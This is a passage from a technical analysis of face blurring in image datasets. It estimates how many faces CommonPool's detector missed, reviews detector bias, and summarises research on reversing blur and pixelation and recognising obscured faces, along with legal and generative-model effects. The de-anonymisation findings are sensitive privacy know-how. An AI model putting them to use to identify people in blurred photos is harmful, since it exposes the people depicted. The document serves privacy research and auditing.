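The remaining setting is the score threshold of 0.3, the default in SCRFD's published code for drawing boxes on pictures. The builders found that it worked well on their data but give no results for other thresholds, so it's unclear how many more faces a lower one would have caught.

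### Fifty misses in 3,293 pictures

To test these settings, Gadre and colleagues ran the detector on 3,293 random CommonPool images and checked the results by eye. They also ran Rekognition on the same images. They didn't count cartoons of fictional people as faces, and they counted an image as a miss if even one clearly visible face had no box.

They published percentages but no counts. The counts follow from the percentages, because every wrong answer is either a miss or a false alarm. Let N be the number of pictures, F the number with a face, A the accuracy, R the recall and P the precision. There are (1 − R)F misses and RF(1/P − 1) false alarms, and together they must equal (1 − A)N. Solving for F gives

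$$F=\frac{(1-A)N}{(1-R)+R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)}=\frac{0.0613\times 3293}{0.0947+0.2879}\approx 528$$

The first three rows of the table come from this calculation, and the percentages are the builders' own.

| | SCRFD-10G | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Face pictures found | 478 | 495 |
| Face pictures missed | 50 | 33 |
| False alarms | 152 | 80 |
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |
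| Accuracy | 93.87% | 96.57% |

The counts are almost certainly right, because both columns give 528 pictures with faces and these whole numbers reproduce all six percentages to two decimal places. About 16% of the pictures have a face, close to the 17% in ImageNet.

SCRFD missed 50 of 3,293 pictures, or 1.5%. The same share of 12.8 billion pictures is about 190 million. The builders don't make this estimate, and because it rests on only 50 misses, its 95% interval runs from roughly 145 to 255 million.

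Rekognition would have done better, but its 33 misses still scale up to about 130 million pictures. Part of its lead over SCRFD may be luck, since it missed only 17 fewer pictures.

It would also have been expensive. At the price Yang and colleagues paid for ImageNet, CommonPool would have cost about $13 million before any bulk discount.

SCRFD's false alarms extrapolate to about 590 million pictures, about three times as many as its misses. Since CommonPool's builders only blur the faces detected, they could probably have accepted even more false alarms to reduce the misses.

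### Another count, from 100,000 pictures

The 2025 privacy audit of CommonPool used a larger sample but a narrower search. That April, the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the pool, ran Rekognition on 100,000 of those images, and compared the results with the face boxes that CommonPool's builders had published.

SCRFD found a face in about 25,000 of the pictures and Rekognition in about 19,000. The higher total doesn't show that SCRFD missed fewer faces, since both totals include false alarms. In about 3,000 pictures, Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD did, and in 1,445 of these SCRFD found none.

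The auditors looked at all 1,445 and found a real human face in 854 (59.1%). Another 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and the remaining 234 were false positives from Rekognition.

If SCRFD missed a face in 854 of every 100,000 pictures, it missed faces in about 109 million pictures across the whole pool. The auditors give a 95% interval of 102 to 117 million and emphasise the lower end. A 99% interval would run from 100 to 119 million.

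These numbers are for the pool as its builders assembled it. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked for the auditors. Assuming that dead links are no more likely than live ones to lead to a missed face, someone who downloaded the whole pool that month would have received about 86 million of the 109 million pictures, and earlier users would have received more.

### What the missed faces look like

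In most of the 854 pictures, the face box covers less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square. A stranger would struggle to recognise anyone from a face that size. But the auditors also found many high-quality pictures of faces. They don't say how many, although these pictures matter most. If a tenth of the total were high-quality, the pool would contain about 11 million of them.

To compare missed faces with found ones, the auditors drew 400 pictures of each kind, all with a single human face.

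| Average, as measured by Rekognition or from the pixels | Face found by SCRFD | Face missed by SCRFD |
|---|---|---|
| Size of face box | 100.4 | 29.6 |
| Pixel brightness | 119.6 | 98.2 |
| Share labelled female | 42% | 33% |
| Estimated age | 34.3 | 26.2 |

The audit calls the first row an area, but the numbers look more like side lengths in pixels, because an area of 100 square pixels would make the average found face only 10 pixels wide. Either way, the missed faces are much smaller than the found ones, as expected after the images were shrunk to 224 pixels.

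Even a tiny face can be identifiable. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name and 155 with a location, either in the caption or in the picture. Some were screenshots with a clear profile photo next to the person's full name. Another 48 unmistakably showed a child under 13, which scales up to about 6 million unblurred pictures of children.

The auditors also ran a separate text search for people whose full names appeared with their religion, race or sexual orientation. It found 139 pictures with a human face, of which 20 (14%) had no face box, compared with a miss rate of 9.5% in the builders' test. With only 20 misses, the difference could be due to chance, but unblurred faces are especially unwelcome in pictures like these.

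### Why do the two estimates differ?

The builders' test implies about 190 million missed pictures, and the audit implies about 109 million. The estimates probably differ mostly because the test and the audit measured different things.

| | Builders' test | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the sample | 3,293 | 100,000 |
| Pictures that people inspected for misses | All of them | 1,445 chosen with Rekognition |
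| What counts as a miss | Any clearly visible face without a box | A real face in a picture with no boxes |
| Pictures with a miss | 50 (1.5%) | 854 (0.85%) |
| Scaled to 12.8 billion | 194 million | 109 million |
| 95% interval | 145 to 255 million | 102 to 117 million |

The audit leaves out two kinds of picture. The first is pictures in which Rekognition also found no face. In the builders' test, Rekognition missed 33 face pictures and SCRFD missed 50, so both could have missed up to 33 of the same pictures. The second is pictures in which SCRFD found some of the faces but not all, such as a family portrait with three blurred faces and a clear one. The audit's sample might contain about 1,550 of these, which the auditors didn't check by hand. If 59% of them also had a real missed face, they would add about 118 million pictures to the total.

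The audit's rate would give 28 misses in 3,293 pictures. It seems quite plausible that the other 22 of the builders' 50 misses were pictures that Rekognition also missed, or pictures in which SCRFD found somebody else's face, in which case the two studies agree.

The builders counted only clearly visible faces, whereas the auditors counted any human face that Rekognition found, including very small ones. The builders would probably have counted some of the 854 as successes.

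SCRFD flagged 25% of the pictures in the audit, but at most 680 of 3,293 (21%) in the builders' test. That upper limit assumes it found at least one face in every picture that counted as a miss. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. Perhaps the builders ignored boxes on cartoons instead of counting them as false alarms.

The audit gives the better minimum, because its sample is large and a person confirmed every face. The builders' test is small, but people looked at every picture, so it is probably closer to the true number of pictures with a clearly visible unblurred face. Its rate of 1.5% puts CommonPool between RedCaps (0.16%) and mmc4-ff (2.5%), although those two figures rest on different standards for what counts as a leftover face.

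### Do human checkers catch the rest?

ImageNet is small enough for crowdworkers to correct the face detector's output, and Yang and colleagues measured how much this helped. They picked 20 categories in which they expected the detector, Rekognition, to do badly: ten random mammal categories, because it might mistake the animals' faces for human ones, and the ten categories in which it had found the most faces. Two graduate students then counted the errors in 50 pictures from each category, before and after the crowdworkers' corrections.

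Rekognition missed an average of 2.15 faces per 50 pictures, and 0.95 remained after the corrections. Those averages include pictures of mammals, which had no missed faces. In the ten categories full of people, the averages were 4.3 before the corrections and 1.9 after.

| Category (50 pictures each) | Faces missed by Rekognition | Still missing after crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Volleyball | 10 | 5 |
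| Balance beam | 9 | 5 |
| Basketball | 7 | 2 |
| Maypole | 7 | 5 |
| Unicycle | 6 | 1 |
| Five others together | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 19 |

The crowdworkers removed 85 of 110 wrong boxes (77%) but added only 24 of 43 missing ones (56%). A box around a gorilla's head is easy to notice, but a worker has to search the stands at a volleyball match to see that one spectator has no box. Most pictures needed no correction, which probably gave workers little reason to search carefully.

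These are counts of faces, while the CommonPool figures are counts of pictures, so they aren't directly comparable. The students also didn't publish the total number of faces, so their results don't give a miss rate.

If all of ImageNet had 0.95 missed faces per 50 pictures, about 27,000 faces would remain unboxed, under 5% of the total. This is a rough upper limit, and the true number should be well below it, because Yang and colleagues chose the categories they checked to be difficult and expect far fewer errors elsewhere.

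Nobody could pay people to look through 12.8 billion pictures, but a builder has cheaper ways to catch more faces:

- **Use larger pictures.** Running SCRFD at 640 × 640 pixels would take about eight times as much computing as 224 × 224. A builder could limit this to pictures that are large to begin with, since enlarging a small one adds no detail.
- **Lower the threshold.** This costs almost no extra computing and should catch faces that scored just under 0.3. It won't help with faces so small that the detector gives them a score near zero.
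- **Add another detector.** Blurring every face that either SCRFD or Rekognition found would have left at most 33 misses in the builders' test, and fewer if the two detectors tended to miss different pictures.

CommonPool's published face boxes date from when the pool was made, so a better detector helps only users who run it on the images themselves. Anyone who uses the pool can do this without its builders.

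### Whose faces go unblurred?

Yang and colleagues warn that automatic tools used alone are likely to protect majority groups better, which is one reason they paid for human checking. CommonPool had no human checking, so its builders instead tested the detector for bias on the validation set of FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. The detector found the central face in every picture.

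This result is reassuring about portraits but is weak evidence about CommonPool. In FairFace, the face is central and fills much of the picture, so it stays large even at 224 pixels. The detector missed none of these faces, but it missed one in ten face pictures in CommonPool. The faces that SCRFD misses are mostly small and often dark. Because every group got a perfect score on FairFace, the test can't show whether the detector would perform differently between groups on harder pictures.

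In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested six detectors on damaged pictures. They took 66,662 pictures from four datasets and damaged each one in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five strengths. The detectors were three commercial services (Rekognition, Microsoft's and Google's) and three academic models, which did not include SCRFD.

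Each detector was scored by how much its boxes on the damaged picture differed from its boxes on the clean one, with larger differences counting as worse performance.

- **Skin tone.** All six detectors did worse on people with darker skin. Only one of the four datasets had skin labels, on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use.
- **Lighting.** Five of the six did worse on dimly lit people. In dim light, the gap between darker and lighter skin disappeared.
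- **Age.** The oldest group always did worse than the middle-aged one. The gap was widest in MIAP, a dataset of whole scenes that sometimes contain several people, which is closer to CommonPool than a set of portraits is.
- **Gender.** Detectors did worse on people who looked masculine in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and worse on people who looked feminine in four.

The commercial detectors were no more even-handed than the academic ones, so paying for Rekognition wouldn't obviously have made CommonPool's blurring fairer.

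These results measure how closely a detector's output on a damaged picture matches its output on the clean one, so we can't use them to tell how many more faces it misses in one group than in another. Missing the same face in both pictures counts as perfect agreement. A box that shifts by a few pixels lowers the score, even though blurring it would still cover most of the face. Dooley and colleagues chose this method to isolate the effect of the damage, and because their datasets had no hand-drawn face boxes to compare with.

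The real misses in the CommonPool audit partly fit the same pattern. Missed faces were darker in pixel brightness than detected ones and more often labelled male. If 42% of detected faces and 33% of missed ones are labelled female, a face labelled male was about one and a half times as likely to be missed as one labelled female. With 400 pictures in each group, the true ratio could be between 1.1 and 2.

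The missed faces in the audit were about eight years younger on average, which doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about older people. Younger people may appear more often in pictures with small faces, such as team photographs and screenshots of profile pages. Rekognition also estimated the ages and genders, and it is less reliable on a face 20 pixels wide.

Brightness has a similar problem. A face can have low pixel values because the room was dark, because the person has dark skin, or both. The audit didn't label skin tone, so it can't show whether CommonPool leaves more dark-skinned people unblurred, although the results from the six other detectors make that a reasonable worry.

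A direct test would be fairly easy. Facebook's Casual Conversations dataset contains videos of actors, with labels for skin tone, lighting, age and gender. A researcher could take one frame per actor, shrink it until the face is 10 to 20 pixels wide, and run SCRFD with CommonPool's threshold. The miss rate for each group would be the share of its frames in which the actor's face gets no box.

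## Does a blurred face still reveal who the person is?

A blurred face can still reveal who the person is, especially to software that is given a short list of candidates and the blur settings. A flat rectangle hides the face completely, and very coarse pixelation hides nearly all of it. But none of these methods hides the clothes, the place or the caption, any of which can also identify the person.

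### Why software can undo a blur

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 120. A mild blur replaces each value with three quarters of itself plus a quarter of the other, giving 105 and 115. Anyone who knows this formula can recover the original values. The blur keeps the sum at 220 and halves the difference, so the original difference was 20 and the pixels were 100 and 120.

Pixelation replaces the pixels in a block with their average. Two pixels of 90 and 130 both become 110, as does any other pair with the same average, so you can't tell from the result which pair was there. Covering the face with an overlay removes the average too.

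Like the mild blur in this example, exact Gaussian blur of a whole picture is invertible, meaning that two different pictures never produce the same blurred picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to people by treating each person as a range of possible pictures, taken from different angles and in different light, and measuring how far apart two people's ranges are. Exact blur leaves that distance unchanged, overlaying reduces it to zero, and pixelation can reduce it but never increase it.

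Real software rounds its results, so they aren't exact. If a heavier blur mixes the same two pixels almost equally, 51 to 49, they become 109.8 and 110.2. Both round to 110, so the difference between them is lost.

Rounding destroys fine detail first. Imagine light and dark stripes across a face, with f light-dark cycles from one side to the other. Gaussian blur multiplies their contrast by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}$$

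where s is the radius of the blur (its standard deviation) as a fraction of the face's width. ImageNet's radius is a tenth of the face box's diagonal, so s is about 0.14 for a square box. The last column of the table is for stripes that start 100 brightness levels above and below the average, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Cycles across the face | Contrast left | Levels above and below average |
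|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67 |
| 2 | 21% | 21 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.005 |

Rounding shifts a pixel's value by up to half a level, which hides most detail at about four or more cycles across the face. Large faces keep slightly more detail because rounding errors partly cancel over many pixels. Showing one cycle takes at least two pixels, so ImageNet's blur leaves only about as much detail as a sharp picture of a face six to eight pixels wide.

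### Reading blurred house numbers

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested how well software can undo the rounded blur that common programs produce. They assumed the attacker knows the exact program, its settings and the position of the mask. They call this a strong requirement but somewhat realistic, since some dataset builders publish their blurring code. It's certainly realistic for CommonPool, whose download tool is public.

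They would ideally have measured how often software recognises real people, but they considered this unethical and used handwritten digits, house numbers from Street View and licence plates instead. After reversing each treatment, they checked how often a model trained to read clear characters read the recovered characters correctly. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after reversal, in percent.

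| Treatment | House numbers | Handwritten digits | Licence plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 56.8 → 84.2 | 47.8 → 79.8 | 35 → 88 |
| Heavier blur | 29.6 → 55.4 | 12.9 → 58.8 | 26 → 60 |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 25.9 → 25.9 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 24.6 → 24.6 |
| Pixelation, one block | 19.6 → 19.6 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 22 → 22 |

The lighter blur used on house numbers and handwritten digits is ImageNet's setting. The model read 94.5% of house numbers correctly without blur, and reversing the lighter blur recovered almost three quarters of the lost accuracy. The heavier blur, with a radius of a seventh of the diagonal, protected the digits better, but reversing it still roughly doubled accuracy on house numbers.

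Reversal did not work against pixelation, because many different images of digits can produce the same 16 blocks. The 25.9% score for house numbers is only 6.3 points above the 19.6% a model would get by always answering "1", the most common digit in that set.

Pixelation did worse in a second test, in which the attacker has digits obfuscated in the same way and knows what each one is. The attacker can train a model on these to read obfuscated digits without restoring them.

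| Treatment | House numbers read | Handwritten digits read |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 84% | 97.6% |
| Heavier blur | 72% | 95.8% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 55.1% | 83.5% |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 blocks | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| Pixelation, one block | 19.6% | 22.1% |

The colours of 16 blocks are often enough to tell which of the ten digits a house-number image shows, though not enough to restore the image. Adding noise to the blocks, as DP-Pix does, lowered the accuracy on house numbers only to 49.2%, probably because Mahloujifar and colleagues added very little noise.

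They recommend pixelation and DP-Pix "when used with the right parameters", but 4 × 4 blocks look too fine when the attacker has few options to choose from. A single block is much safer. In their accuracy tests, which used single-block pixelation, it reduced accuracy about as little as blurring did, so a builder could switch to it without losing much accuracy.

### From digits to faces

These percentages don't apply directly to faces. There are only ten digits, and they have very different shapes, whereas two faces may differ only in small details that the blur removes. But an attacker seldom has to consider everyone in the world. An employer who wants to know which of 40 employees attended a protest has to choose among only 40 faces, which is much easier.

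*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) tested the automatic face blurring that YouTube had offered since 2012 and suggested for protest footage. The researchers used YouTube to blur portraits of 40 people, then trained a simple network on eight blurred portraits of each person. On the remaining portraits, the network named the right person 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The right person was among its top five guesses 85.75% of the time. The researchers couldn't identify the blurred faces by eye.

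The network did even better on pixelated portraits, recognising 96% of them when each was reduced to about 6 × 7 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. ImageNet's blur should leave a similar amount of detail, so it probably offers little protection against somebody with a short list of possible people and good portraits of everyone on it. Recognition is harder in larger groups. Among 530 celebrities, McPherson and colleagues recognised 57.6% of faces reduced to a grid of 14 × 14 blocks, which is about twice as fine in each direction, and 75.5% of clear faces.

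*Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (Hao, Güera and colleagues, 2019) used the same collection of celebrity images to compare eight ways of hiding a face. Gaussian blur failed against some of the attacks tested, even when the blur was strong. The most effective methods replaced each face with an average of several similar faces or with a generated face.

In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) ran the closest counterpart to Meta's reversal test on real faces. They trained a model to restore hidden faces using pictures of 4,500 celebrities, then tested it on 300 others. A standard face-recognition program compared the restored faces with clear pictures of the same people. Of the 15 methods of hiding faces they tested, 11 were at least partly reversible, including Gaussian blur and pixelation.

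Pixelation's failure here is consistent with Meta's result. The restoring model had learned what faces generally look like, so it could estimate what the blocks had removed. Meta's method didn't use such information. Restoration worked much less well on synthetic faces, where recognition never exceeded 15%.

The attacker doesn't need training pictures of the people in question. Todt and colleagues got similar results for most obfuscation methods after training on computer-generated faces. Knowing the method matters more. Accuracy fell as the training blur became less like the blur on the target pictures, and it dropped sharply when the training pictures had a different kind of obfuscation.

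However, their blur was much lighter than ImageNet's. It averaged over at most 14 pixels in each direction on faces 224 pixels wide, whereas ImageNet's setting would give a face of that size a blur radius of about 30 pixels. Mahloujifar and colleagues reversed ImageNet's blur on some real faces, but they show the results only as illustrations and didn't measure whether anyone could recognise the faces. ImageNet's blur therefore probably stops software from picking a stranger out of thousands by the face alone, but the relevant experiments don't confirm this because they used either digits or a lighter blur.

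### Uniforms, places and names

Even a perfect blur covers only the face, so the rest of the image can still reveal who someone is. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh et al., 2016) describes a system that recognises people in social media photographs, even when the head is hidden. It concludes that a handful of pictures of someone is enough to threaten that person's privacy. Mahloujifar and colleagues did not study clues outside the face, but they note that a footballer whose face is covered could still be identified by team uniform and number.

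A caption can identify a person even when their face is blurred. CommonPool's download tool blurs detected faces but leaves names in the captions and in any text within the pictures. Hong and colleagues found one caption that names a high-school student at a queer event, and blurring that student's face would do very little to hide their identity.

The download tool also saves the data that the camera stored with each picture, which can include its location. Hong and colleagues downloaded a thousandth of the pool and found about 102,000 pictures with a location field. They checked 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. Coordinates can help identify a person whose face is blurred, for example if the picture shows them in their own garden.

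### Race and gender after blurring

Blurring the training pictures doesn't stop a model from learning about faces in general. Gadre and colleagues trained a large CLIP model on 1.4 billion pairs from CommonPool with the detected faces blurred. They then used it to predict the labelled race, gender and age of people in portraits from FairFace and UTKFace, a similar collection.

| Collection | Race (white or non-white) | Gender (male or female) | Age (nine ranges) |
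|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 86.4% | 91.7% | 34.3% |
| UTKFace | 86.2% | 93.8% | 39.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% on race and gender and 11% on age. The race score for FairFace is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of its seven racial groups count as non-white, and a model that always predicted "non-white" would score about 80%. UTKFace is more evenly split, so its race score is better evidence. The gender scores are high for both datasets.

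Gadre and colleagues suggest that the model learned from faces that the detector missed, from clues outside the face, and from skin colour. All three are plausible. At the miss rate in their detector test, about 20 million of 1.4 billion pictures would include a clearly visible unblurred face. Hair and clothing often indicate gender. Blurring keeps the overall colour of a face, as does pixelation with a single block, so only overlaying would remove skin colour from the face itself.

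They also trained a model on a mixture that included other datasets with unblurred faces. It scored about two points higher than the first model on gender, but ten points lower on race in FairFace. The two training sets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of blurring, but the first model didn't need many unblurred faces to learn gender.

Predicting someone's race or gender can shorten a list of candidates, but it doesn't identify the person. It also shows that developers can't assume a model trained on blurred faces will learn nothing that applies to clear ones.

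### A blur that users can switch off

Reversing the blur in CommonPool is mostly pointless because each user downloads the original pictures and blurs them locally. Anyone can get a clear picture by changing the download tool's settings or opening the picture's link in a browser. Reversal is a more serious concern for datasets whose builders release only blurred copies.

The published table of links also includes the coordinates of every detected face, in about 3.2 billion pictures if the audit's sample is representative. Even with the false alarms, these coordinates save most of the work of finding faces for anyone who wants to cut them out and build a face-recognition system.

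There are practical reasons to publish the boxes that mark faces. CommonPool's builders can't blur pictures on other people's websites, and without the boxes, each user's download tool would have to detect the faces itself, which takes far more computing power. The boxes also let others check the detector's work, as Hong and colleagues did. Distributing blurred copies would avoid both publishing the boxes and the extra computing, but it would mean storing billions of pictures and republishing other people's photographs.

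By the time of the 2025 audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool and its smaller versions, 2.2 million times. That count doesn't show how many users kept the blurring on.

### Are blurred pictures still personal data?

Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool is still personal data even though its faces are blurred. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if anyone can see it online. It becomes anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

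The legal definition of personal data is broad, and Hong and colleagues doubt that a simple blur takes a picture outside it. Software may reverse the blur, hair or posture may identify the person, or someone may match the picture with another one. They accept that a strong enough blur could take an individual picture outside the definition, or at least stop the face from counting as biometric data. But if the caption names the person, the picture and caption together are still personal data.

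American state laws have more exceptions. California's privacy law exempts "de-identified" information, which can't reasonably be linked to a particular person or used to infer something about them. California and Oregon also exempt some publicly available information. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption doesn't cover indiscriminate scraping, because a scraper has no reasonable basis for believing that the person in a photograph chose to make it public. Oregon requires consent for using any personal data about a child.

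Whether a privacy law applies also depends on who uses the data. California's law covers only businesses, so it probably didn't apply to the academics who built CommonPool, but it could apply to a large company that trains a model on the dataset. The GDPR can apply to organisations outside Europe. European regulators asserted that it covered Clearview AI, an American company that scraped Europeans' photographs. That case involved unblurred faces, though, so it doesn't settle how much blurring is enough.

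If the GDPR applies, a company must have a lawful basis for using the pictures, tell people about it as far as is practical, and respond when somebody asks it to delete their data. Blurring can make deletion requests harder to handle, because the company can't easily use face recognition to find all the pictures of a person if it has blurred their face in most of them.

This is a legal analysis by researchers, and a court might draw the line elsewhere. CommonPool's entries include a caption and a link to the original picture, so many of them probably wouldn't be anonymous even with a perfect blur. A picture with a rectangle over the face and no caption or link would have a much stronger claim to being anonymous.

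## What happens to pictures of people when a generator is trained on blurred or filtered images?

A generator trained on blurred faces should learn to draw blurred faces, but published counts of how often this happens are hard to find. A generator trained on pictures without people can barely draw people. The evidence for this comes mainly from GLIDE (filtered), the version of its image generator that OpenAI released in 2021 after removing pictures of people from the training data.

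### Why a generator learns the blur

A classifier can ignore a blurred face because it is scored only on the label it predicts. The correct label for a picture of a barber chair is "barber chair", whether or not the customer's face is blurred.

Classifiers trained on blurred pictures still develop some sensitivity to clear faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes MILAN, a program that writes a short description of whatever makes a neuron in an image network respond. MILAN found 142 face-selective neurons in networks trained on the blurred ImageNet that Yang and colleagues released, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary version. The networks may have learned to respond to faces from the ones that the checkers missed.

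A generator has to produce the whole picture, blur included. GLIDE, like many image generators, is a diffusion model. During training, a computer adds random noise ε to a picture, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. For a noisy picture x at step t, *GLIDE* gives the penalty, before averaging, as

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

where the second term is the network's prediction. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean picture, since removing the noise leaves the picture.

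If nearly every face a generator trained on was blurred, it will usually produce blurred faces. The model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, and training has pushed it to predict blurred pixels. For example, two neighbouring pixels at the edge of an eye might have brightness 60 and 140 in the original photograph, and 95 and 105 after blurring. A network that guesses 60 and 140 for the blurred copy is wrong by 35 on each pixel, so training pushes it towards 95 and 105.

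Most of the faces that a detector misses are small, so a generator that imitated the blurred CommonPool perfectly would blur nearly every close-up portrait but leave some faces in the background clear. In most photographs, the faces in the background are the blurrier ones.

Gadre and colleagues warn that blurring "may be more detrimental in generative settings", but they trained only CLIP models and did not test this prediction. They still blurred faces because their benchmark mostly tests recognition.

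### OASIS with blurred faces

In *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis*, Berrada, Verbeek and colleagues (2024) directly measured how blurring affects a generator. They retrained OASIS, which turns a label map into a photograph. A label map gives every pixel a category, such as "person" or "road".

OASIS trains two networks, a discriminator and a generator, against each other. The discriminator learns to assign each pixel of a real picture to its category and each pixel of a generated picture to an extra category, "fake". The generator learns to draw pixels that the discriminator assigns to the right category. If all the faces in the real pictures are blurred, a sharp face is a sign of a fake, so training pushes the generator to blur faces too.

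For COCO-Stuff and ADE-20K, Berrada and colleagues found each face with a detector, traced its outline with Meta's Segment Anything model (SAM), and blurred only the area inside the outline. For Cityscapes, they used a public release in which faces and licence plates were already blurred. They then trained OASIS on these images with its original code and compared its results with those of the published version, which was trained on unblurred faces.

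| Dataset | FID, clear | FID, blurred | Label agreement, clear | Label agreement, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff | 17.0 | 18.8 (+1.8) | 52.1 | 47.1 (−5.0) |
| ADE-20K | 28.3 | 29.1 (+0.8) | 53.5 | 49.6 (−3.9) |
| Cityscapes | 47.7 | 48.0 (+0.3) | 72.0 | 71.6 (−0.4) |

Label agreement measures how well the generated picture follows the plan. A separate network, Mask2Former, labels every pixel of the generated picture. The score for each category is the number of pixels that have that label in both the plan and Mask2Former's output, divided by the number that have it in at least one. Label agreement is the average of these scores. If the plan has 100 "person" pixels and Mask2Former finds 90, of which 80 are in the right place, the score for "person" is 80 out of 110, or 73%.

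Both scores got worse on all three datasets, with the largest losses on COCO-Stuff and the smallest on Cityscapes. We would expect this pattern if blurring caused the losses, because Hukkelås and Lindseth found that a much larger share of people have a detectable face in COCO than in Cityscapes.

However, most of the drop in label agreement must come from categories other than "person". COCO-Stuff has 183 categories, so even a fall from 100% to zero on "person" would lower the average by only about half a point, but the average fell by 5.0 points. On ADE-20K, with 151 categories, "person" could account for at most 0.7 of the 3.9 points.

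The rest must come from categories such as furniture, animals and sky. Blurring could affect some of these indirectly, because people often appear next to them. But the retrained OASIS may also be slightly worse than the published one for reasons unrelated to faces. Berrada and colleagues compared one new training run per dataset with the published model. They didn't retrain OASIS on clear pictures, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from retraining alone.

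Mask2Former could also be responsible for part of the drop. If it was trained on photographs with clear faces, it may fail to label a well-drawn person whose face is blurred. Its scores also don't measure realism, since generated pictures can evidently be easier to label than real ones. On ADE-20K, real photographs score 45.3, while pictures from the original OASIS score 53.5.

On Cityscapes, the blurred licence plates may have contributed to the small losses as well.

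### A blurred face can get a good FID

The FID scores have a different problem, because Berrada and colleagues compared the blurred run's output with blurred real pictures, while the published score was based on clear ones.

In the one-number version of FID, suppose the number measures the sharpness of faces, with a mean of 10 in clear photographs and 6 in blurred ones, and the same spread in both. A generator that imitates the blurred photographs perfectly scores 0 against them and 16 against the clear ones. A generator that imitates the clear photographs perfectly gets the opposite scores. Because a lower FID is better, a generator gets a better score against blurred pictures if it reproduces the blur.

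The 1.8-point loss on COCO-Stuff therefore means that the retrained OASIS imitated blurred pictures somewhat less well than the original imitated clear ones. It doesn't measure how bad the blurred faces look. The loss might well be larger if the retrained model's images were compared with clear photographs, although the network used to compute FID is not very sensitive to faces.

Scoring against blurred pictures isn't unusual. *The Curse of Conditions* (2025) describes generators trained and evaluated on the face-blurred ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels. At that size most faces are only a few pixels wide, so the blur hardly shows. The choice of dataset version should matter more for larger pictures.

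Berrada and colleagues' generator, DP-SIMS, was also trained on blurred images. On COCO-Stuff it had an FID of 13.6, compared with 18.8 for the retrained OASIS. The comparison is fair because both used the same blurred data, and the improvement is almost three times the loss that the team attributes to blurring. A developer who cares only about FID would therefore gain more from a better design than from clear faces. Neither score measures the quality of faces specifically, so a developer who needs portraits would have to inspect the faces directly.

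### Where did PixArt-α's blurred faces go?

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PIXART-α*, trained the text-to-image model PixArt-α partly on 10 million pictures from SA-1B, the dataset behind SAM. Meta released SA-1B with the faces blurred, so the model's output is a good place to look for blurred faces. The researchers list counting objects, drawing details such as hands, and writing text as weaknesses, but not blurred faces.

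The order of training may explain this. PixArt-α was trained on three sets of pictures in turn. Multiplying the number of training steps by the number of pictures per step gives the amount of training on each set.

| Training pictures | Number of pictures | Pictures processed, counting repeats | Average views per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 million | 0.3 billion | about 310 |
| SA-1B | 10 million | 1.7 billion | about 170 |
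| JourneyDB and an internal collection | 14 million | 1.3 billion | about 90 |

After the SA-1B stage, the model processed another 1.3 billion pictures from other sources. If those had clear faces, as seems likely, it had many chances to learn to generate faces without blur. All the training at 512 × 512 pixels and above used these later pictures, so the model was never trained on an SA-1B face at those resolutions. Similarly, image classifiers trained first on blurred faces and then on clear ones usually lose little accuracy.

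The captions may have helped too. Chen and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to write a detailed description of each SA-1B picture. If a description mentioned a blurred face, PixArt-α could learn to draw the blur only when a prompt mentions it. A developer could try this deliberately by adding "with a blurred face" to those pictures' captions. The model would still need other pictures with clear faces to learn to draw faces without the blur.

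The PixArt-α team has published a checkpoint, *PixArt-XL-2-SAM-256x256*, which, judging by its name, is the model as it stood after the SA-1B stage. Its 39-byte documentation file is too short to contain a useful note about faces. Anyone could test whether the model ever produced blurred faces by generating a few hundred portraits with this checkpoint and a few hundred with the finished model, then counting the blurred faces in each set.

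Replacing the faces in the training pictures with synthetic ones would avoid the problem, because a generator that closely imitates those pictures would draw a face instead of a blur. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes the web dataset behind Stable Diffusion, suggests this as a way to remove private faces while still letting models learn what a face looks like. But the generator would also reproduce the replacement tool's flaws, such as the low resolution of DeepPrivacy2's faces.

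### GLIDE (filtered): a generator without people

To train GLIDE (filtered), OpenAI collected several hundred million images from the internet and filtered out images of people, violent images and some hate symbols. It built its own classifier because it wanted to find people of all demographics in all kinds of surroundings, which *GLIDE* describes as often difficult for face detectors.

The team labelled several thousand random pictures by whether they showed people. They shrank each picture until its shorter side was 224 pixels, took three crops along the longer side, and used a CLIP model to turn each crop into a list of numbers. They averaged the three lists and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, to separate pictures with people from the rest. They then shifted the boundary until the classifier missed fewer than 1% of the pictures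 with people.

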